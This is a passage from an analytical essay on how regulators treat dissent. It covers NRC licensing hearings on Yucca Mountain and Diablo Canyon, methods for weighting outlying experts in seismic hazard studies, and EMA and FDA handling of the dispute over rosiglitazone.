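This objection shows how the admissibility test works. It was specific because it named a barrier and a date, and its basis was DOE's own timetable. It was within the scope of the proceeding because it concerned the proposed repository, not whether the country should bury its waste elsewhere. It was material because DOE's dose calculation relied on the shields. Nevada supported it with expert opinion and established a genuine dispute by citing the passages in the application that described the shields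 and the plan for installing them.

Nevada did not have to show that the repository would exceed the dose limits, which were 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year for the rest of the first million years. That would have been difficult, because DOE had calculated average doses at least 50 times lower. Only DOE and the NRC could run a full model of the repository, so requiring every objector to recalculate the dose would have excluded nearly all technical challenges.

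Petitioners filed about 320 contentions, 229 of them from Nevada. In May 2009, three licensing boards admitted 299, including more than 200 of Nevada's. Supporters of the project could also take part. The same decision gave standing to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, according to a footnote in the NRC's proposal to change the hearing rules, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026).

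The test filters objections by the objector's resources as well as by merit. Nevada had experienced lawyers, a team of specialists and two decades to study the site, so an admission rate above 90 per cent does not show that the test is lenient. A local group with one volunteer expert and 60 days would probably have lost many of the same arguments for lack of references.

The boards never ruled on the merits of Nevada's objections. The Obama administration had promised to abandon Yucca Mountain, and DOE asked to withdraw its application in March 2010. A board refused, because Congress had ordered the NRC to consider the application. The Commission split two to two on whether to overturn that ruling, and with money running out, the board suspended the proceeding in September 2011.

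A federal court ordered the NRC to resume work in 2013, and the agency spent its remaining funds mainly on finishing the staff's safety review. In volumes published in 2014 and 2015, the staff accepted DOE's case for long-term safety but recommended against authorising construction because DOE did not control all the necessary land and water rights. The review is evidence for DOE on the corrosion questions, but the staff had not cross-examined anyone, and Nevada had not had the chance to challenge their reasoning before a board.

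### Dissent by the NRC's own staff

An NRC employee who disagrees with a colleague or manager can use two formal procedures. The first, non-concurrence, applies before a decision. NRC documents need the agreement of several specialists and managers, and any of them can decline to sign and write down why. The manager responsible for the document must reply in writing. The agency can still issue the document, but the objection and the reply stay on file.

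An NRC employee can challenge a position the agency has already taken by filing a written Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Managers then appoint a small panel of staff who did not work on the disputed decision, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel interviews those involved and reports to a senior manager, who makes the decision. The employee can appeal that decision, usually to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official.

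This process has clear advantages over the way the Swedish regulator SSM handled Björn Dverstorp's memorandum on the copper canister. The dissenter knows who is considering the objection and receives reasons, and the file records the disagreement. The main weakness is a lack of independence. The panel members work for the agency whose decision they are examining, and an official responsible for that agency's work makes the final decision.

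### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Diablo Canyon is a nuclear power plant with two reactors on the coast of California. Its operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), learned in 2008 of a previously unknown fault, the Shoreline fault, less than a kilometre offshore. In 2011 PG&E sent the NRC a new study of the local geology. Michael Peck, then the NRC's senior resident inspector at the plant, thought the study showed that the reactors were outside the terms of their licence.

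Peck's argument, reproduced in Friends of the Earth's *Differing Professional Opinion*, started from PG&E's own results. The company had found that three local faults could shake the plant significantly harder than the earthquake at the centre of its design basis, the set of conditions the plant must be able to withstand. PG&E's estimates for the three faults were between about 0.6 and 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, compared with 0.4 g for the design earthquake.

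PG&E and most of the NRC's staff compared the new estimates with a different figure. Geologists had recognised a larger offshore fault, the Hosgri, in the 1970s while the plant was under construction. PG&E had then shown that the reactors could shut down safely after shaking of 0.75 g. All three new estimates were below that figure, so the staff considered the plant safe.

Peck did not accept that the Hosgri analysis could cover the new faults, because the NRC had allowed less cautious engineering methods for that fault alone. Under the standard methods, some equipment might fail at a lower level of shaking. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Diablo Canyon* summarises his objection as two findings: PG&E had not fully checked whether shaking from the Shoreline fault could damage vital equipment, and its related evaluations used methods and assumptions the NRC did not accept.

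The two sides therefore agreed on how hard the ground might shake but disagreed about which limit applied. Peck's dissent was an undercutting challenge to the legal and engineering argument for continued operation. According to a summary in the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, Peck noted no immediate or significant safety issue but warned that running a plant outside its design basis erodes the margin of safety. Campaigners who presented the dissent as proof of imminent danger claimed more than Peck had.

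Peck used both internal procedures. According to *Summary of the Diablo Canyon Differing Profession Opinion (DPO)* (Peck, 2014), Peck began with a non-concurrence in 2012. It did not change the agency's position, and in July 2013 Peck filed a DPO, arguing that PG&E needed a licence amendment to account for the new faults and that the reactors should not run until the company had shown that they met the standard.

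The panel ruled against Peck, New Times reported, and the responsible senior manager agreed. Peck appealed, and the executive director for operations rejected the appeal in September 2014, almost 14 months after the filing. Peck nonetheless said, "The agency carefully considered my recommendations."

For most of that time the public did not know about the dispute. Peck had asked the NRC to publish the DPO, but according to a petition to the NRC by Committee to Bridge the Gap (2014), nobody outside the agency knew it existed until the Associated Press reported on it on 25 August 2014. The NRC released the file about two weeks later. In an internal email dated 10 September, included in the NRC's *DPO Case File* (2014), a staff member wrote that there would "likely be a lot of public interest" in Diablo Canyon that day and that the executive director needed the decision to be public.

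Employees may write more frankly if a dissent stays confidential while a panel considers it, and the panel faces less outside pressure. These reasons for confidentiality are weaker when the dissenter wants the dissent published and the plant keeps running. Outsiders who could have used Peck's analysis in a hearing request did not know about it for more than a year.

Even with the file, outsiders would have struggled to get Peck's question before a board. PG&E had applied to renew the plant's licences, but a renewal proceeding deals mainly with ageing equipment and environmental effects, so it did not cover whether the plant's existing earthquake protection was adequate. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, instead argued that PG&E's environmental report had ignored the Shoreline fault when it compared ways to limit the harm from a severe accident. A board admitted that contention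 in 2010. PG&E appealed, and in 2011 the NRC narrowed the contention but let it proceed. The group could therefore litigate how the fault affected the environmental comparison, but not Peck's more basic question.

Later evidence favours the NRC's judgement that the plant was safe enough to run. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency made American plants recalculate their earthquake hazards. PG&E submitted a full seismic risk analysis in 2018, and NRC staff concluded that no further regulatory action was necessary. This evidence is not fully independent, because PG&E produced the analysis and the same agency accepted it. It also does not settle whether PG&E had complied with its licence in 2013. Peck's reputation survived the dispute, and the president of the California Public Utilities Commission later put Peck forward for the independent committee that reviews safety at Diablo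 Canyon.

One case cannot show how often such dissents succeed, and a count of overturned decisions would be a poor measure. It would omit drafts that managers rewrite to avoid a non-concurrence, and it would class Peck's complaint as a failure although the new hazard study addressed part of it. Staff opinion of the process is a useful second measure, and there are warning signs. A 2018 NRC study of reprisals against staff who raised concerns reported that fear of reprisal discouraged some employees from speaking up. In 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers petitioned it as private citizens about a design fault in power supplies that could disable safety equipment. This suggests they doubted that internal procedures would produce timely action.

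### New deadlines in 2025 and 2026

The US government has been speeding up nuclear licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 set deadlines for certain reactor applications, and President Trump went further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. Under the order, the NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on an application to keep an existing one running within a year. It must also weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

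The old hearing procedure could not meet these deadlines because boards usually waited for the staff to finish their technical review before hearing evidence. In March 2026 the NRC proposed to start hearings much sooner and to require more evidence in petitioners' first filing. The final rule, published in November, took effect on 3 December.

According to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, the most complex cases, such as a new reactor that does not use an already approved design, go on a "standard" track. Most licence renewals are "focused" cases, and certain small increases in a reactor's power are "expedited".

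| Track | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the hearing, from the public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

On the standard track, the board has 135 days to reach an initial decision on admitted contentions. It can extend its deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". A hearing normally starts as soon as the board admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or one side wants the dispute dismissed first.

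The final rule is easier on objectors than the proposal was. It does not raise the standard for admitting contentions, and the NRC dropped its plan to make petitioners submit more of their evidence at the start. But the rule also removes the staff's duty to compile a hearing file and generally exempts internal text and voice messages from disclosure. Outsiders will have fewer ways to discover that the staff disagreed among themselves, so they will depend more on the agency to publish its dissent files.

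Starting early should do little harm to a well-prepared objector, because a safety contention must challenge the developer's application, not the staff's review of it. The fixed deadline is a bigger problem when an objection depends on new evidence. Some of the Swedish copper experiments ran for years, far longer than 135 days. The March proposal allowed a second round of hearings on new information within the 18 months, but someone would still have to produce that information in time.

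The government has also changed two checks that do not depend on an outside objector. One is the hearing that the NRC must by law hold on every new reactor, even if nobody contests it. Commissioners previously used this hearing to confirm that the staff's finished review was adequate. *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the NRC moved to hold it near the start of the process, with more emphasis on public engagement. A hearing held that early cannot check the staff's review, because the staff will not have done it yet.

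The other check is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The narrower scope should save time on familiar designs, but it depends on someone being able to tell in advance which issues are routine.

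### Do hearings cause delay or find errors?

The NRC has tried for decades to speed up its hearings, and last overhauled them in *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), but they remained slow. The agency's model schedule allowed nine months from the event that triggers the evidence stage to an initial decision, but that stage usually took substantially longer. Boards often granted extra time for ordinary reasons, such as a lawyer's commitments in another case. The law firm Orrick argues in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) that the procedure has sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little effect on safety or the environment.

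The direct costs are modest. Gayed reports the NRC's estimates that 15 proceedings a year will attract hearing requests, that boards will grant requests in about 60 per cent of them, and that about a third will reach an evidence hearing. Participants would spend a total of $59.9 million a year under the old rules, or about $4 million per proceeding, and the new rules should cut the total to $46.5 million. For a reactor that costs billions, delay is the more serious expense, because the developer pays interest while waiting to sell electricity.

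Evidence that formal review catches errors is patchier, and some of the examples campaigners use are weak. At San Onofre, another Californian plant, new steam generators wore out so quickly that the owner closed the reactors for good in 2013. The owner had installed the generators without applying for a licence amendment. Committee to Bridge the Gap (2022) cites a report by the NRC's Inspector General, which found that an amendment review might have revealed the flaws. That finding supports closer scrutiny by the staff, but it does not show that a hearing would have found the problem.

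In 1997 a group of power companies, Private Fuel Storage, applied to store up to 4,000 casks of spent nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, beneath a route used by F-16 fighter jets. The state argued that a jet might crash into the site. The companies calculated an acceptably low risk by assuming that a pilot about to eject would usually steer away from the casks, and the NRC's staff accepted this. In 2003 the licensing board rejected it because the evidence about pilots was too weak. The board put the probability of a crash at more than four in a million a year, above the limit of one in a million.

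The developer then changed its argument and calculated how often a crash would break open a cask. In 2005 the board accepted by two votes to one that this probability was below the limit, and the NRC issued the licence in 2006. Utah's objection exposed a bad assumption that both the developer and the NRC's staff had relied on, although the store eventually met the criterion without that assumption. Unlike the German court in the Brunsbüttel case, the board found the fault before the NRC granted a licence, so the developer could repair its case without leaving casks in an unlicensed building.

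In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the Byron reactors in Illinois because it had no confidence in the quality checks on some contractors' work. The owner inspected the work again, found few serious defects, and received permission that October. The board was right to doubt the evidence, but the plant turned out to be in better condition than the evidence had shown.

In both cases the hearing improved the safety case without proving that the project was dangerous. Whether that justified the delay depends on how likely the second look was to find a serious problem, which nobody knew beforehand. These examples also leave out disputes that a developer settles before the hearing by changing its design or doing another study, so the number of licences refused understates what contentions achieve.

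Yucca Mountain is a poor example for either side. It had more admitted contentions than any other NRC case, but DOE tried to withdraw its application before the boards had heard evidence on them. The contentions therefore did not stop the project or settle whether the Alloy 22 in the waste packages would last.

The new deadlines will cause the most difficulty in cases like Skull Valley, where the decisive calculation came two years after the board rejected the original argument. A board now has to rule after a few months on the evidence it has. Because the developer carries the burden of proof, the board can still decide against it if an admitted objection remains unanswered at the deadline. Objectors will be worse off if boards treat the deadline as a reason to accept an incomplete answer.

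## Earthquake hazard: one outlying expert among five

An NRC licensing board hears both sides of a technical dispute and then rules for one of them. In earthquake engineering, a single number usually has to account for the disagreement, because designers need to know how much shaking a reactor must withstand. That number comes from a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. Experts supply models of where earthquakes start and how hard they shake the ground, and analysts combine the models into a yearly probability that shaking at the site will exceed a given level.

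For rare events, this probability is almost the same as a yearly frequency, which the analysts calculate as

frequency = sum over all sources of (earthquakes a year) × (share of them that shake the site harder than the given level)

Suppose only one fault matters and it produces a large earthquake every 1,000 years. Four experts think one in 1,000 of these earthquakes would exceed the level, which gives a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year. The fifth thinks one in ten would, which gives 10⁻⁴ a year.

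A surprisingly small disagreement about shaking can produce this hundredfold gap. Similar earthquakes cause very different amounts of shaking, and the scatter is roughly lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.6 in natural logarithms, the gap appears when the fifth expert predicts only about three times as much shaking as the others.

### The Livermore and industry studies

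In the 1980s, two teams estimated the seismic hazard at nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are rare and scientists know little about their causes. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the NRC, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, studied most of the same ones. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly for most sites, while the medians were much closer. The difference in means had policy implications, and several follow-up studies failed to explain it fully.

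Livermore asked each of five ground-motion experts to weight a set of models and deliberately kept discussion among them to a minimum. It combined their answers without challenging them, because it did not want to influence their choices. For EPRI, by contrast, a few people at one consulting company held workshops, picked three models and set the weights themselves.

Livermore's results therefore covered a wider range of opinion, which by itself raises a mean. The Department of Energy (1992), in guidelines on using the two studies at its own sites, noted that Livermore's estimates were close to a lognormal distribution. For such a distribution,

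mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. If σ is 1, the mean is 1.6 times the median, and if σ is 2, it is 7.4 times the median. Two studies with the same median can therefore have means that differ more than fourfold, only because one of them includes more disagreement.

One member of the Livermore panel, called Expert 5 in the documents, used a model that predicted far more shaking than the other experts' models and accounted for much of the upper end of the range. The Department of Energy recommended that sites with both studies either keep their older hazard values or use the median curve from each study, leaving Expert 5's model out of Livermore's.

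A later draft put Expert 5 back into one calculation, in which the Department of Energy (DOE) used the medians and the spread of the results to build a substitute for the mean. A reviewer complained, in a comment that DOE printed, that this raised the peak acceleration by about 25 to 40 per cent. The reviewer also pointed to numerous studies that supported leaving Expert 5 out, so dislike of the result was not the only reason for the exclusion.

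A rise of 25 to 40 per cent in acceleration corresponds to a larger rise in frequency. In a Livermore study of a site at Princeton, New Jersey, Savy estimated that shaking above 0.19 g is half as frequent as shaking above 0.13 g. On a curve that steep, the rise in acceleration is equivalent to multiplying the frequency of shaking above a given acceleration by between 1.5 and 1.9. The effect on an ordinary mean was probably greater, because DOE's substitute for it gave extreme results less influence.

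DOE's working group concluded that neither study's mean curve should be used for design. It preferred the medians because they were stable, and Savy also recommended median estimates for design at Princeton. But a median is stable partly because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme answers are from the rest, and the dispute was about an extreme answer. The close agreement between the two medians is also weak confirmation, since DOE found that the studies had used some of the same experts. EPRI never had to exclude an outlier because its small team had chosen the models.

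### What each average assumes

Whether a project gets its licence can depend on the choice of average. The table shows the result when four experts estimate 10⁻⁶ a year and the fifth gives a different figure.

| Fifth expert's estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

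If the fifth expert says 10⁻⁴ and the limit is 10⁻⁵, the project fails on the arithmetic mean and passes on the other two.

Using the arithmetic mean amounts to assuming that the dissenter has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If that is a fair estimate, the mean is the correct average for anyone who cares about expected harm, because a 20 per cent chance of a much higher risk is serious. But in this example nobody has judged the dissenter's chances. The 20 per cent comes from the number of people on the panel, and it would have been 10 per cent if the organisers had invited five more experts who agreed with the majority. The average exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁵ if the dissenter is given more than about a 9 per cent chance of being right.

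The arithmetic mean also treats dissenters unequally. An expert who thinks the hazard is a hundred times higher than the other four think supplies 96 per cent of the total, while one who thinks it is a hundred times lower reduces the mean by only a fifth. Budnitz and colleagues accept this asymmetry in practice and see little reason to reduce the weight of an expert whose estimate is below average.

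The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the five answers. It treats them as imperfect estimates of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. That is reasonable when experts use similar models and differ over details. It makes less sense when the dissenter says that everyone else's model is wrong, because the true frequency is then probably near 10⁻⁶ or near 10⁻⁴ rather than in between. The geometric mean is also awkward for safety work because a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

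The median takes into account only whether the dissenter's estimate is above or below the middle. This limits the influence of a single outlying estimate, whether it is absurd or correct. On a panel of five, a warning has no effect on the median until three experts share it, and those three are already a majority.

### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in early 1993. Some of those involved wanted it to resolve the differences between the two studies. The committee instead decided to write a better procedure for future studies, because it had concluded that such differences came mainly from how analysts handled experts and less from earth science.

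SSHAC's main reform was to separate roles that earlier studies had mixed. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. An evaluator examines all the competing hypotheses, questions the proponents and judges how credible each hypothesis is. An integrator combines the results and takes responsibility for them. The same person can play different roles at different times, but everyone should know which role it is at any moment. Resource experts, such as a geologist who has mapped the local faults, supply information.

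The committee illustrated this with a bridge in southeastern Illinois that must withstand the shaking expected once in 500 years. A geologist who studies ancient earthquakes argues that large ones strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years. If the geologist is right, the design may have to change. The integrator would ask how the geologist identified the earthquakes, what evidence shows they were large, how uncertain the dates are and what other researchers think.

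How far the integrator goes depends on the level of the study:

- At level 1, the integrator reads the literature.
- At level 2, the integrator also contacts the geologist and other specialists.
- At level 3, the integrator brings the competing proponents together to debate in workshops.
- At level 4, a panel of evaluators weighs the evidence, and a facilitator organises the discussion and combines their judgements.

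At every level, the aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would reach, meaning the best-supported estimates, the bulk of credible opinion around them, and the less likely views at either end. Level 4 panel members are therefore asked for both their own assessment and what they think the wider community would conclude from the same information. The experts do not have to agree on the science. In the committee's trial workshops, they disagreed about which single ground-motion model was best but weighted the whole set of models very similarly. This shows that the procedure can produce agreement, but not that the agreed weights are accurate.

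Peer reviewers check both the science and the process. The committee preferred them to take part from the beginning of a complex study, while the analysts can still change their approach, and accepted that this makes the reviewers somewhat less independent.

Equal weights remain the preferred way to combine a level 4 panel's estimates, but only if the members are equally credible, have seen the same evidence and together represent the wider field. Budnitz and colleagues warn that otherwise one indefensibly high estimate can outweigh all the others, as happened in some earlier studies.

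The committee defined an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. Its example was an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity could occur throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, this expert would get a fifth of the weight. The committee thought one per cent would be fairer if nobody else in a field of a hundred specialists held that view.

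In the worked example, giving the dissenter a weight of one per cent would lower the arithmetic mean from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶, well below the limit. The dissenter would still account for about half of that figure, so this solution reduces the influence of an extreme view without removing it.

The one per cent figure is still a count of experts, only in a larger group. The committee told integrators to ask whether an expert's position was representative, not whether it was correct. That question makes the discussion less personal, but someone who has found a real error in a standard model will be unrepresentative by definition. The second half of the outlier definition should protect such a person, because an expert with good data and reasoning does not count as an outlier. But the integrator and the other panel members decide whether the reasoning is good.

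The NRC published a companion to the SSHAC guidelines in 2012, based on 15 years of experience, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised them again. A study's result now has to cover the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. This standard is better for a dissenter because it depends on the quality of the argument rather than on how many specialists share it. It is close to the rule that German courts apply to nuclear licences, except that the experts running the study, rather than judges, decide what is defensible.

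The procedure has spread beyond American reactors. USGS (2009) reviewed experience with several of the larger studies, including one for nuclear plants in Switzerland and another on volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain. Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, advise NRC staff on using expert judgement in risk decisions more generally.

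### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

SSHAC's integrators judge the experts' arguments. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, developed a method that instead tests how accurate the experts are. Each expert answers calibration questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

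Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method gives each expert two scores. The calibration score measures statistical accuracy. Over 20 questions, about 18 true values should fall inside an expert's 90 per cent ranges, so an expert who captures only ten is badly overconfident. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Together, the scores determine the expert's weight, and an expert with very poor calibration can receive none.

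Cooke's method could increase or reduce a dissenter's influence. If Expert 5 had predicted measured shaking better than the other four, the method would have given Expert 5 more than a fifth of the weight, however strange the model looked to colleagues. It gives a majority no automatic advantage, and often a majority should not have one. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

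The validation results favour performance weights, but not on every measure. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that they beat equal weights in 32 of the same 33 studies when the researchers set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favours performance weights. In a stricter test, the researchers set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights won in 26 of the 33. Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted combinations were statistically less accurate than the equally weighted ones. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* reports that a similar exercise with 62 studies also favoured performance weights.

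For many decisions, a much narrower range is worth a small loss of accuracy. But a licensing body worried about a rare disaster may prefer a wider, slightly more accurate range, because narrowing it may remove the values the dissenter was warning about. Cooke also helped write some of the main validation studies, although anyone can check the scoring against the recorded answers.

A bigger problem is finding suitable questions. Analysts can't check answers about shaking that occurs once in a million years, so they would have to ask about recordings of smaller earthquakes and assume that skill at predicting those carries over to very rare ones. The method also scores experts rather than their arguments, so if a poorly calibrated expert noticed a mistake, the low weight would hide it. Cooke's method is therefore probably best used to check whether a panel's confidence is justified, while evaluators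 examine the dissenter's argument separately.

### Cost, judgement and later earthquakes

SSHAC studies are expensive. Budnitz and colleagues had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more, and recommended cheaper levels for less critical projects. A level 4 study makes sense for a reactor, but most objectors cannot afford one and can take part in a sponsor's study only if invited.

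The reliance on integrators is harder to fix. They help choose the experts, run the debates and decide when someone's view deserves less weight. The selection rules for one earthquake study at Yucca Mountain allowed the organisers to remove an expert who became the proponent of a single model to the exclusion of all others. The rule has a good purpose, because the procedure needs evaluators who will weigh competing models. But many sincere dissenters also fit that description. Those removed as evaluators should still be allowed to argue as proponents, and the final report should record what they said.

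In a statement printed with the committee's report, the sponsors firmly supported giving less weight to an outlying interpretation if it persisted. EPRI's members would have had to pay for stronger plants if Expert 5's view had prevailed, and one committee member managed the geosciences department at Pacific Gas and Electric, the operator of Diablo Canyon. The arithmetic against equal weights is sound despite these interests, but they are a reason to have outsiders review how the integrators treat a dissenter. The National Academies panel that examined the guidelines thought their most important message was that careful selection of experts and skilful facilitation can improve a hazard study.

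In *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, the engineering geologist Ellis Krinitzsky questioned the whole idea of combining expert opinions, including the assumption that a group of experts must be the best way to master a problem. His criticism applies to SSHAC as much as to Livermore. If scientists do not know what causes earthquakes in the eastern United States, a well-run workshop will describe their uncertainty better but cannot remove it.

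Estimates for that region later rose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates* records that NRC staff opened a formal inquiry in June 2005 into what higher hazard estimates meant for existing plants in the central and eastern states. In March 2012, after Fukushima, the agency required all American plants to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard. The higher estimates show that the earlier figures were less settled than their stable medians suggested, but not that Expert 5 was right. Expert 5's model could have been wrong even if the hazard at some plants was higher than the majority thought.

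In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its design basis, and both reactors shut down safely. North Anna's design was older than the Livermore and EPRI studies, so the earthquake did not test either of them directly. One such event is also weak evidence about a whole method. If each of Livermore's 69 sites had a one in 10,000 chance per year of shaking beyond its design level, this would happen at one of them about every 145 years. At one in 1,000, it would happen about every 14 years.

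Ground-motion models are easier to test than the final hazard figures, because every moderate earthquake near a recording instrument provides measurements to compare with the predictions. For evidence about stronger shaking, geologists in southern California have studied precariously balanced rocks that a violent earthquake would have toppled. The rocks have survived for thousands of years, which suggests that some hazard maps overstated the shaking there. Such tests can show that a dissenter's model predicts too much shaking, or that everyone else's predicts too little, without anyone having to decide how much weight to give the dissenter's opinion.

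## Medicines: published dissent and later evidence on who was right

Medicines provide much more evidence about who was right than earthquakes do. Once a drug is on sale, thousands of people take it, and researchers can run further trials on the disputed point. Medicines regulators also publish many of their internal disagreements, so researchers should be able to count how often the dissenters were right.

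The developer in these cases is a drug company, and its application serves as the safety case. The company has to show that the drug is effective as well as acceptably safe, because even mild side effects are not worth risking if the drug does not work.

### Named dissent in Europe

A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union. Each member state appoints one member, and the committee can add as many as five experts. The EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) requires two members to work on each new application. One, the rapporteur, writes the assessment, and the other writes either a critique of it or a separate full report.

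The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, an opinion needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, so an absent member without a proxy in effect votes no. An application that falls short gets a negative opinion, which puts the burden of proof on the company. But the same rule applies to proposals to suspend or withdraw a licence, so once a medicine is on sale, the members who want it removed need the majority.

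Committee members who disagree with an opinion must explain why in writing. The committee names them in the opinion, attaches their statements and makes their reasons public. The rule covers only committee members, so a staff scientist in the position of Björn Dverstorp, the Swedish regulator's internal critic of the copper canister, would still need a member to raise the objection.

Dissent is fairly rare. According to OncoDaily's *From Ambition to Execution*, the committee reached 92 per cent of its 2024 opinions by consensus. The figure doesn't show why. Most applications may have been straightforward, discussion may have persuaded the doubters, or some members may not have wanted their names on a lone objection.

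A company that receives a negative opinion can ask for a re-examination by new rapporteurs, limited to the points the company raises and the data the committee already had. Committee members who lose a vote have no similar right under the rules.

### Votes and disputes at the FDA

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), staff scientists review the application and officials decide. The FDA can also ask an advisory committee of outside experts, with some patient, consumer and industry representatives, to discuss a drug and vote on it, normally in public. The vote does not bind the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that the FDA's action eventually matched the vote in 88 per cent of the cases they could compare. The number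 of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

FDA scientists who think a decision is wrong can use a formal procedure called scientific dispute resolution. The scientist files a written appeal, a review board considers it, the chief scientist reports to the commissioner, and the commissioner decides. As in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for staff dissent, a senior official of the same agency makes the final decision.

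Thirty days after approving a new drug, the FDA has to publish its scientific reviews, including any in which a reviewer recommended refusal.

### Rosiglitazone: a warning from outside

Rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Early trials had recorded more heart and circulation problems among patients who took it. According to the review *Thiazolidinediones*, the European regulator therefore asked in 2000 for a long-term study, which became the RECORD trial.

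The best-known objection to rosiglitazone came from Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic, who had no role in the FDA's review. In May 2007 they published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 42 trials of the drug. They could do this because a 2004 court settlement in New York had forced GSK to post its trial results on a public website, according to Medical Xpress (2010).

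The odds ratio for a heart attack was 1.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.98. For a rare event, an odds ratio of 1.43 means a risk about 43 per cent higher. The data were compatible with anything from a 3 per cent increase to almost a doubling. For death from heart and circulatory disease, the ratio was 1.64, but its interval of 0.98 to 2.74 included 1, the value for no effect.

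The absolute numbers were small. According to an NEJM summary, about 0.6 per cent of some 28,000 patients had a heart attack in trials that mostly lasted 6 to 12 months. That is fewer than 200 heart attacks. If the risk without the drug was 0.5 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.43 would raise it to about 0.7 per cent, or two extra heart attacks for every 1,000 patients.

With so few events, the result depended heavily on the statistical method. The trials had not been designed to measure heart risks, and Nissen and Wolski did not have the original patient records. When one group in a trial had no heart attacks, analysts could not calculate an ordinary ratio, so they had to leave the trial out or add a fraction of an event to each group. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a later review, notes that the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some other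 corrections, although all the meta-analyses it covered pointed towards harm. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew on many of the same trials.

In July 2007 an FDA advisory committee voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone increased the risk of reduced blood flow to the heart. The FDA kept the drug on the market but strengthened its warning and required a trial, later called TIDE, to compare it with pioglitazone, the other available drug of the same type.

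The final results of the RECORD trial, published in 2009, showed no increase in heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Critics did not trust them because doctors and patients had known who was taking rosiglitazone, which can affect how they report and classify symptoms. In February 2010 the US Senate Finance Committee published a report on documents suggesting that GSK had failed to publish studies (*Baucus Applauds FDA Avandia Decision*, 2010). Nissen and Wolski then updated their analysis to 56 trials and again found an increase in heart attacks, this time of 28 to 39 per cent.

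A second advisory panel met in July 2010 and voted 20 to 12 to keep the drug available. The Associated Press' *US restricts, EU bans controversial diabetes pill* (2010) reports that 10 of the 20 wanted it available only on a limited basis. So although a majority voted to keep the drug available, 22 of the 32 wanted at least to limit access.

On 23 September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients whose diabetes other drugs could not control, and the EMA recommended suspending it. NEJM's *FDA and EMA Split on Fate of Avandia* (2010) reports that the FDA also halted the TIDE trial and told GSK to have independent scientists re-examine the RECORD trial.

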